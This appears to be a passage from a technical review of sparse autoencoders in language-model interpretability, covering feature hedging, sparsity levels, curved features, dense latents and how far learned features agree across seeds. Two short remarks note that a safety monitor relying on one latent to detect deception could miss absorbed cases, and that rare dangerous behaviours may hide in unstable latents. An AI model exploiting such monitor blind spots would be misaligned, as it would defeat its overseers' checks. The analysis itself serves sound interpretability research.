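If an SAE has too few latents, minimising reconstruction error causes a different kind of mixing. Suppose the SAE in the opening example has only one latent. If its column is A, it misses B on a quarter of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.25. The best column points roughly along A + 0.62B and reduces the error to just under 0.10. Both columns give the same L0, so limiting L0 would not prevent the mixing.

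Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one cleanly.
- When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.
- When they were merely positively correlated, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one.
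- When they were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help.

An SAE with enough latents learned the true features in both cases where the features were merely correlated. Ordinary correlation therefore does not prevent an SAE with the right size and sparsity from learning them.

Real SAEs are probably too narrow. To test for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should shed the parts that the new latents now represent. The team measured how far the old columns had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tried. A single latent added to another SAE responded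 to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked "rel", an attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

It is hard to choose a size for an SAE because widening it reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more.

### The wrong number of active latents

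An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them can be active at once. In the opening example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 has an average error of 0.25 with the true dictionary and 0 with the fused one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proves a general version. Suppose two perpendicular features are present with strengths a and b, but the limit allows only the stronger one's latent to be active. Turning that latent's column slightly towards the missing feature, by an amount ε, lowers the squared error by about 2εab. On inputs where the other feature is absent or has its own latent active, the turn adds an error proportional only to ε², so for small ε it lowers the error overall. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training that starts there moves away from it.

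An SAE with too low an L0 mixed correlated features in a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When an SAE was started at the true dictionary and trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features picked up some of the correlated one, in positive amounts when the correlation was positive and negative amounts when it was negative. There was no mixing without correlation. The proof does not explain why the sign of the mixing matches the sign of the correlation, because the product ab is always positive. The difference may arise because the proof leaves out the SAE's offsets, which can account for a feature's average presence.

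In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, SAEs trained at an L0 of 5 or 18 both mixed features. At 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was affected. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, so here they would reject the correct dictionary. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training led SAEs to the true features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

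The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of columns. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0, because mixing features makes columns resemble each other. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that value. Because most public SAEs with a reported L0 are below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

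The evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200. The cosine measure assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular, and its minimum was broad in one layer of Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. In the earlier absorption study, the single latents that best detected first letters in the first half of Gemma's layers came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 50, and the best L0 differed between letters. There may be no single correct L0 for all latents, since the newer study found signs that some latents were active too often and others too rarely at an L0 of 750.

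### Correlated factors in disentanglement

Disentanglement researchers had already met a similar problem. When the factors are independent, as in the 2019 theorem, the disentangled solution scores the same on the training objective as some entangled ones. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) showed that when the factors are correlated, the disentangled solution scores worse.

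Träuble and colleagues use the example of foot length and body height, which vary together in any realistic collection of people. A VAE assumes that its latent variables are independent. If it stores the two factors separately, it assigns too much probability to tall people with tiny feet, which makes the real data less likely under the model. Träuble and colleagues prove that, if some smooth and reversible mapping turns the correlated factors into independent variables, such a model can match the true distribution of the data only if its representation is entangled.

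If two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.9, their sum and difference are independent. A model that stores the sum and difference, suitably rescaled, fits the data perfectly, while one that stores each factor separately loses 0.83 in log-likelihood per image.

The team then tested whether the extra penalties in disentanglement methods could overcome this disadvantage. They trained the six methods from the 2019 study, with six settings and five seeds, on versions of dSprites and two other datasets in which one pair of factors was correlated. This gave 2,880 models, and further experiments with extra supervision brought the total to 4,260. For each pair of factors, they computed a score that is higher when the two are harder to separate.

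On Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered 3D objects, the score for object size and viewing angle rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest, while the median for the uncorrelated pairs stayed near 0.09. The models typically used one latent variable for the direction in which the two factors varied together and another for the perpendicular direction, much like the sum and difference above. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets. On dSprites, for example, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, compared with a median of 0.13 for the other pairs. Metrics that average over all factors did not reveal the problem.

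A VAE with an independent prior is at a disadvantage whenever factors are correlated, even if it has enough latent variables. An SAE with enough latents and the right L0 can tolerate moderate correlation, but an L1 penalty still favours the wrong dictionary when features are nested.

### What each architecture assumes

SAEs have other assumptions built in besides sparsity. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder's nonlinear function also limits which concepts a latent can isolate. A latent stands for a single concept only if its receptive field, the region of activation space where it is active, matches the region the concept occupies.

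In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU gives each latent its own activation threshold), a latent's receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose two concepts share a direction, one at strength 1 and the other at strength 3. Any half-space that contains strength 1 but excludes strength 3 also contains the origin, so a latent for the weaker concept must also activate either on the stronger one or on inputs with neither.

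In a TopK SAE, only the k latents that respond most strongly are active, so the boundaries depend on how the latents' responses compare. This suits concepts that differ in angle, and it can handle some cases that a flat boundary cannot. But k is the same for every input. If k is 3, a concept gets three latents whether it varies along one line or in six dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs don't have this limitation because the number of active latents can change from one input to the next.

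Hindupur and colleagues liken their argument to the 2019 result about inductive biases. They report that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions, in both synthetic data and real activations, and conclude that no architecture is best for every model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds on their work and points out that the usual architectures all assume a concept is a direction. Other dictionary methods treat concepts as points and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of a few of them.

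The strongest claim, that an SAE determines what can be seen at all, goes further than the argument about receptive fields supports. Several latents together can carry information about a concept even when no single latent isolates it. A researcher who reads latents one at a time could miss such a concept, while a classifier trained on the whole code might find it. Whether real concepts violate the SAE's assumptions depends on the geometry of language-model activations.

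### Is sparsity still the better assumption?

Defenders of sparsity can give a reason for it, whereas β-VAE's independent Gaussian prior was largely a mathematical convenience. Few of the things a language model knows about are relevant to any one word, and if superposition is real, we should expect sparse features. Sparsity also helps choose between rotated solutions that would otherwise fit equally well.

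These are good reasons to think that features are sparse. But training relies on the stronger claim that the dictionary with the fewest active latents is the true one, and the nested example shows that this can be false even when every feature is sparse. The Gaussian prior fails differently, because it misdescribes the data whenever factors are correlated.

If B never occurs without A, the activations alone cannot show whether the network has a feature B or a feature A + B. The fused code also loses no information, since A is present whenever either latent is active, so the fused dictionary is arguably not wrong. In a real network, though, interventions can help determine which features the model uses. For "short", experiments showed that the model's answer depended on the "starts with S" direction, which the SAE did not represent with a separate latent on that word. A safety monitor that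 relied on one latent to detect deception could fail in the same way, missing the cases that a more specific latent had absorbed.

Training more SAEs with different seeds would not necessarily reveal such errors. In the 2019 study, different seeds gave different results because the objective did not single out one solution. With nested features, the objective favours the wrong dictionary in every run, so several SAEs could learn very similar dictionaries with the same mistake.

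## Do language-model activations have the sparse linear structure that sparse autoencoders assume?

The evidence so far suggests that language-model activations only partly fit this structure. Many common concepts behave like fixed directions in the two text-embedding models where researchers have tested this most thoroughly. Continuous quantities such as dates and colours often trace curves instead, and a few variables are active on a large share of tokens. The uniqueness theorems assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If they aren't, an SAE can still reconstruct them closely, but there is no true dictionary for it to find.

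The assumption has four parts, and each could fail while the others hold:

- Each feature has one fixed direction, and only its strength varies.
- Features add, so a feature contributes the same vector whatever else is present.
- Few features are active on any one input.
- The list of features is finite, so a large enough dictionary could hold all of them.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the linear representation hypothesis has usually combined two claims, that representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that activations are sparse sums of them. They dispute only the first. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (each feature adds a vector) from linear accessibility (a later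 layer can read the feature with a linear probe). They prove that, if activations are sparse enough, one layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons and keep them linearly accessible. This doesn't show that trained networks store that many.

### The case for a fixed list

The most developed case comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg. They assume that every activation is exactly

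f(x) = A z(x)

where A has M columns of length 1, and z(x) has at most K active entries, none of them negative. They also assume that any group of up to 2K columns is safely far from linear dependence. They call the features in z "atomic".

Their first theorem extends Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness result, which compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Suppose the true dictionary has M columns and every combination of K features occurs, with varied strengths. Then any well-conditioned dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly needs at least K active latents on some input, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M columns. The proof links each true column to the columns that rebuild it in the alternative dictionary. If the alternative always used fewer than 2K active latents, a matching argument would pair each true column with a different column of the alternative,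 which would therefore have at least M columns.

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once each appears without the other. Nested features, like those SAEs got wrong in the earlier examples, never meet this condition because one of them always occurs with the other.

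The second theorem, which the team calls the recovery principle, covers SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features and reconstruct imperfectly. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. The SAE must have the right sparsity, a loss within a constant factor of the best possible and well-conditioned columns. Every feature must also sometimes occur without each of the others.

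The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−1.6), an exponent the team used in simulations, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to m^0.375, where m is the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is about 23 times an unspecified constant. The simulations recovered a much larger fraction of the features, and the team says the bound is probably not tight.

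### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should recur in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both.
3. Large enough SAEs should recover general features and their specific cases together.

They tested these on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, raising k from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. They counted two latents as a match if their columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could match only one other.

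In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE when compared by the direction of their columns. Comparing them by when they were active gave 59.7% and 66.4%. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, only 48.5% and 38.9% of columns persisted. The theory predicts that common features are recovered first, and in SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones.

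To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one with only Wikipedia-based sources and one without any. Between 26% and 59% of the columns matched across pairs of SAEs. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the share that matched was usually 0% and never above 15%. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, since those that explain similar amounts of variance can rotate into one another when the data change slightly. SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, which researchers have also studied, would be a harder control.

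The third test used categories with known answers, such as the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomy of species. On average, single latents detected these categories best in the two largest SAEs. In one Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" detected 96% of the words starting with "ab". The best latent detected 24% in the SAE with 2,048 latents, because other latents fired on the specific cases instead, and 95% in the largest SAE. A parent feature that splits as SAEs grow can therefore reappear in a still larger one.

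The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had k = 128, so too tight a sparsity limit may have caused it. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning that most SAEs are too sparse. It doesn't settle the question of absorption, though. In the team's theorem for nested features, the specific feature can be stronger than the general one. In that case, an SAE cannot move part of the general direction into the specific latent, because the general latent would sometimes need a negative value. In the earlier example of absorption, both features always had strength 1. Nobody has established how freely feature strengths vary in a real model.

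These tests used text embeddings, whereas most interpretability work studies the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. An embedding summarises a whole text, and no later layer uses it, so researchers can't edit a feature and watch the model's next word change. Embeddings also have no direct counterpart to variables such as a token's position. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about SAEs trained on the residual stream of Llama or GPT-2, and Peng and colleagues call testing those the natural next step. Even within embeddings, some features appeared only in particular contexts. For example, no SAE reliably detected a city's continent until the team phrased the input as a question about the continent.

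The predictions also follow from an assumption weaker than the theory, that texts form common, well-separated clusters. Every SAE could then learn a latent for each cluster even if no exact decomposition exists. The SAEs did differ from ordinary clustering, however. When the team increased the number of k-means clusters, all the clusters became smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many common latents and added rare ones. The team acknowledges that the limits on width and sparsity explain part of this pattern.

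### Features that are not directions

The best-known counterexample is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle. The day depends on the angle around the circle, so no single direction encodes it. Horizontal position alone would confuse days on the upper half with days on the lower half. Horizontal and vertical position aren't two independent features either, because each limits what the other can be.

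*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, looked for more such shapes. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, usually with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The team put temperatures, ages, years, days, colours and places into fixed prompts, such as "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used other texts for formality, sentence length and political bias. Years formed a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface.

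They classified temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. A straight line fits the linear representation hypothesis as it stands, since the strength of one feature can represent the temperature, for example. But they describe the shapes they found as often curved, and a curved line doesn't fit the hypothesis.

To test whether the model uses these shapes, they averaged the activations for successive ranges of temperature, joined neighbouring averages with straight segments, and moved one prompt's activation from point to point along this path. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. This is good evidence that position along the path affects the model's predictions, but weaker evidence for curvature, because several ordinary features that gradually replace one another would also produce smooth changes.

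The team still assumes that features add. In their model, an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, and the linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. They do not claim that networks work this way. Their steering test adds a change measured on one type of prompt to another prompt of the same type, so it doesn't show whether a feature contributes the same vector in a different context. Peng and colleagues have some indirect evidence that it does, since the latents they found for colours respond to colour codes, texts in several languages and paintings. But these are the strongest examples for each latent, and they show only that the same latent responds in different contexts, which doesn't establish that its contribution stays the same.

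### How an SAE covers a curve

An SAE can approximate a curved feature more closely by using more latents. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, codes are non-negative, and only one latent can be active at a time. Each decoder column then covers the arc nearest to it, and the SAE reconstructs every point on that arc as a multiple of the column. The average squared error is 0.064 with 7 evenly spaced columns, 0.023 with 12, and 0.006 with 24.

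If two latents can be active at once, three columns can reconstruct the circle perfectly. Every point lies between two neighbouring columns and is a sum of positive multiples of them. The SAE divides the circle into three arcs and uses a different pair of columns for each.

In the evenly spaced cases, you could turn all the columns by any angle without changing the error. With two active latents, any three columns can reconstruct the whole circle, evenly spaced or not, as long as every gap between neighbours is less than 180 degrees. So infinitely many dictionaries are equally good, and none of them is the true one. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because three columns in a plane fail the spark condition for two active latents. With only one active latent, no finite dictionary can reconstruct the whole circle.

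The circle also has no correct number of latents, because an SAE trained with an L1 penalty can always lower its loss a little by placing more of them on the circle. For perfect reconstructions with two active latents, the average L1 penalty is 1.65 with three evenly spaced decoder columns and 1.02 with twelve. If a feature has only one direction, adding a second latent along it does not lower the loss.

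Bhalla and colleagues call this covering of a manifold by local latents tiling. They contrast it with capture, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the whole space around the manifold and is active at every point on it. Tiling is either shattering, in which different latents cover different regions with little overlap, or dilution, in which many overlapping latents are active together and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

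A first test used synthetic data that mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best at about k = 4. With a smaller k, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and with a larger k, redundant latents also became active.

In Llama, the SAEs were diluted. For each concept, the team added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the remaining error, and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction quality levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. On the years data, many latents responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Someone who inspected one of these latents would find a plausible but narrow meaning and miss the helix.

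Tiling could also explain why different SAEs disagree. The team found that the columns of different SAEs matched only weakly, but their codes for points on a particular manifold matched strongly. The SAEs had preserved the same shape with different latents. But the comparison included SAEs with different architectures, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from curvature.

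Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curves too. For the 366 dates of the year, they used only the activations of 12 month-related latents in their largest Gemini SAE. Plotting the two or three main directions of variation in these activations gave a shape much like the one in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents gave a similar result for 374 colours. So a curve in a plot doesn't rule out atomic features. But these results aren't evidence for atomic features either, since latents that tile a curve would produce the same picture. The team also chose these latents by inspection.

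### Features that are active on many tokens

Some latents violate the sparsity assumption. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) examined the most frequently active latents in many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The top two always represented the same things. One was stronger later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens. The other was stronger earlier in the text and was active on about 35%. A third recurring latent, which responded to repetition, was active on about 20%.

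Every token has a position in the text, so a variable for position should be dense. Gao and colleagues suspected that the two position latents would have been active even more often if the TopK limit had not cut off their small values. The network may still use a single direction for a dense variable like this, so only the sparsity assumption would fail.

A few dense variables may do little harm. On an average token, the three latents together account for slightly less than one of the k active latents. But sparsity does not help separate dense variables from each other, so if there are several, the rotation problem returns among them. Position is also one reason some researchers have built assumptions about time into SAEs.

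Dense latents can also be artefacts of training. Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found pairs whose columns pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The rarer latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it existed to cancel mistaken activations of the other. Such pairs may also arise because an SAE whose codes cannot be negative needs two opposite columns to represent a variable that can be positive or negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which counts latents active more than 10% of the time as dense, argues that they are genuine features. It is possible that some dense latents are genuine features and others are artefacts.

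### The error that remains

If activations were exactly sparse sums of directions, an SAE with enough latents, and enough of them active on each token, could reconstruct the activations perfectly. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama with the standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka architectures explained between 84% and 96% of the variance. The only one above 89% was a standard SAE. Its L1 penalty does not fix the number of active latents, so it may have used many more per token than the others.

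The team trained SAEs of several architectures with 32,768 and 65,536 latents at the same k or target L0. Doubling the width changed the explained variance by at most 1.3 percentage points, and sometimes reduced it. Raising k from 64 to 256 in the narrower SAEs added 1 to 3 points.

This could happen even if the list of features is finite, for two reasons. First, training must account for some of the shortfall, because a wider TopK SAE can always copy a narrower one and leave its extra latents unused, yet the wider one did worse in both TopK comparisons. Second, many features may be very rare. In Peng and colleagues' theory, the error of a dictionary that keeps only the m most common features is at most proportional to T(m). Doubling the width cuts T(m) by about a third if feature frequencies fall as i^(−1.6), but by only 7%, about the size of the changes in Llama, if they fall as i^(−1.1).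 An SAE's error would then shrink very slowly even if the theory were entirely correct.

Slow improvement is therefore consistent with both a long list of rare features and curves that need ever more latents. Either way, the latents don't yet explain roughly a seventh of the variance in these Llama activations, and reading the latents can't rule out that the unexplained part contains something important.

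### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict good reconstruction, many interpretable latents and some disagreement between SAEs. They differ in what should happen in more specific tests.

| Test | If activations are mostly sparse sums of directions | If linear pieces approximate curves |
|---|---|---|
| Add latents while keeping L0 high enough | The latents for a concept stop multiplying, and related columns become less alike | The latents keep multiplying, and neighbouring columns become more alike |
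| Measure the error at values between those that the latents favour | No regular pattern | The error tends to rise between them when L0 is low |
| Retrain on a new seed or new data | Frequent latents return | The codes trace the same shape, but the latents sit at different places along it |

On the first test, the evidence from letters favours directions. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAEs, the median cosine similarity between columns for words starting with "a" and columns for words starting with "a" and a particular second letter fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice the k, so this supports their advice to raise both together. But spelling is a favourable case, because the 26 possible first letters are discrete.

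On the third test, the evidence differs by subject. In embeddings, many common latents recur across widths and datasets, while on the Llama manifolds the shape recurs but the latents do not. The most natural reading is that each account is right about different concepts, but the two teams used different models and different measures of agreement, which may partly explain the difference.

A direct comparison would run the same tests on discrete and continuous concepts in one residual stream. The 12 latents for months would be a good place to start. If months are atomic features, a wider SAE should keep those latents alongside any new ones for single days. If the latents instead cover segments of a continuous curve, a wider SAE should replace them with narrower ones covering weeks or days, and an even wider SAE should divide those again.

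## How much do the learned features depend on the random seed and the dictionary size?

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights usually learn many of the same latents and some different ones. Estimates of the shared fraction range from under 4% to more than 90%, partly because the SAEs studied differ and partly because researchers use different criteria for deciding that two latents are the same.

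### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To find the counterparts, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every decoder column of one SAE and every column of the other. The value is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose that two tiny SAEs, P and Q, give these values:

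| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| P3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

There are six ways to give each latent of P its own partner in Q. The best one pairs P1 with Q1, P2 with Q3 and P3 with Q2, and its cosines (0.95, 0.72 and 0.70) average 0.79. Pairing the latents in the order listed gives an average of 0.73. With thousands of latents there are too many pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

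Song and colleagues use the pairwise mean correlation, which is this average computed from absolute values. Other researchers report the share of latents whose match reaches a threshold. Here all three latents match at a threshold of 0.7, but only P1 does at 0.75. The same pair of dictionaries can therefore score 0.79 by the average, and either 100% or 33% by the share, depending on the threshold.

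Some studies compare each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE instead of matching latents one-to-one. If the last two values in P3's row were swapped, P2 and P3 would both be closest to Q3. Nearest-neighbour matching would still match all three latents at 0.7, while one-to-one matching would match only two. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried both methods on real SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the choice made little difference.

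The threshold matters much more. Most studies use 0.7, which is far above chance, since the nearest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.14. But two columns with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart. In the earlier example of nested features, the true dictionary was {A, B} and the sparser, fused one was {A, A + B}. The cosine between B and A + B is 0.707, so a threshold of 0.7 counts the right dictionary and the wrong one as the same.

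A mean correlation has a different weakness, because pairs with little in common still raise it. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines in their SAEs formed two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones, which is a good reason to count close matches instead of averaging the cosines.

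### Why do the published figures differ so much?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP (feedforward layer) in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

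They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of latents were missing from all eight other runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, which the average share doesn't show.

Song and colleagues were more hopeful. Their TopK SAEs had a mean correlation of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. They argued that researchers can achieve high consistency with the right choices and should report it routinely.

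| Study | Activations | Latents | Active latents per token | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | not stated | Share with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,072 | not stated | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 20 | Average absolute decoder cosine | 0.82 |
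| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | 80 | Same | 0.79 |

Part of the disagreement comes only from comparing an average similarity with the share of pairs above a threshold. Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of the 16,383 matched pairs from their Pythia SAEs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. With an average of about 0.82, this implies that between 54% and 83% of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. That range is closer to 42% than the 0.82 average appears to be, but it is still higher.

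The requirement that encoders agree too and the number of active latents, k, may each explain some of the remaining gap. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs share fewer latents as k rises, and Song and colleagues reported the most consistent setting for each architecture. For TopK on Pythia, this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried.

Width probably contributes as well, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs on the same model. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the Gemma and Llama SAEs had similar widths, about 28 and 32 latents per activation dimension, and very different results. Training time should have given Paulo and Belrose more overlap, not less, since they trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues and found that longer training increased overlap. Paulo and Belrose also trained their SAEs on MLP outputs instead of the residual stream,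 although on Pythia they did not find that MLP latents overlapped more.

Choosing k by consistency is risky because SAEs with too low an L0 can fuse the same features in every run. Song and colleagues found that consistency tracked the recovery of true features in synthetic data, and both were best near the true k. But nobody knows the true k for a real model, so picking the most consistent SAE could mean picking one that is too sparse.

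The overlap can be lower than 30%. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a unique match at a threshold of 0.7 between TopK SAEs with different seeds. The amount of training data may affect such results. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Under the same rule that Paulo and Belrose used, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations shared 2.2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 28.9%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents have settled.

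These shares are probably too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

The studies also disagree about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. They also cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, trained on GPT-2, shared more than 90% of their latents. Song and colleagues instead found that the standard ReLU SAE scored lowest on both models (0.47 on Pythia), which they attribute to its many latents that are hardly ever active. An average over the whole dictionary gives these latents the same weight as the others, even though they contribute little to the codes.

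### Latents that return in almost every run

Two or three seeds are too few to tell whether a latent recurs often or reappeared once by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They gave every run the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's, and called this the reappearance rate.

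The mean rate was about 0.75, which is also the typical share of latents that two of these SAEs have in common by this rule. The rate varied widely between latents. About 52% returned in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10%, which they call unstable, returned in at most 5%.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Pythia SAEs, where the rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches and the most frequent had 0.96. In GPT-2, the descriptions a language model wrote for the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with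 "Tro", and a typical stable one to phrases such as "no longer".

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero and measuring the damage to the reconstruction. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the model's next-word predictions. Removing unstable latents did much less harm than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents. Four unstable latents are together active more often than one stable latent, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference.

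This is good evidence that the unstable latents contribute little to average performance, but weaker evidence that they don't matter. A latent that detected a rare but dangerous behaviour would also have almost no effect on the average loss.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. When Paulo and Belrose used more seeds, a curve that levels off above zero also fitted their count of unmatched latents better than one that falls to zero.

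### Where does the instability come from?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the dictionary columns of unstable latents rarely recurred individually across runs, but the subspace they spanned did. The main directions of the unstable columns in one SAE approximated the unstable columns in another nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The researchers concluded that different runs describe the same region of activation space with different sets of columns.

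A small synthetic experiment shows how learned features could come to depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues made 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true features poorly, although the plane itself was somewhat consistent across runs. Directions that share a plane in this way fail the spark condition, so the seed can determine which of many possible sets of columns the SAE learns.

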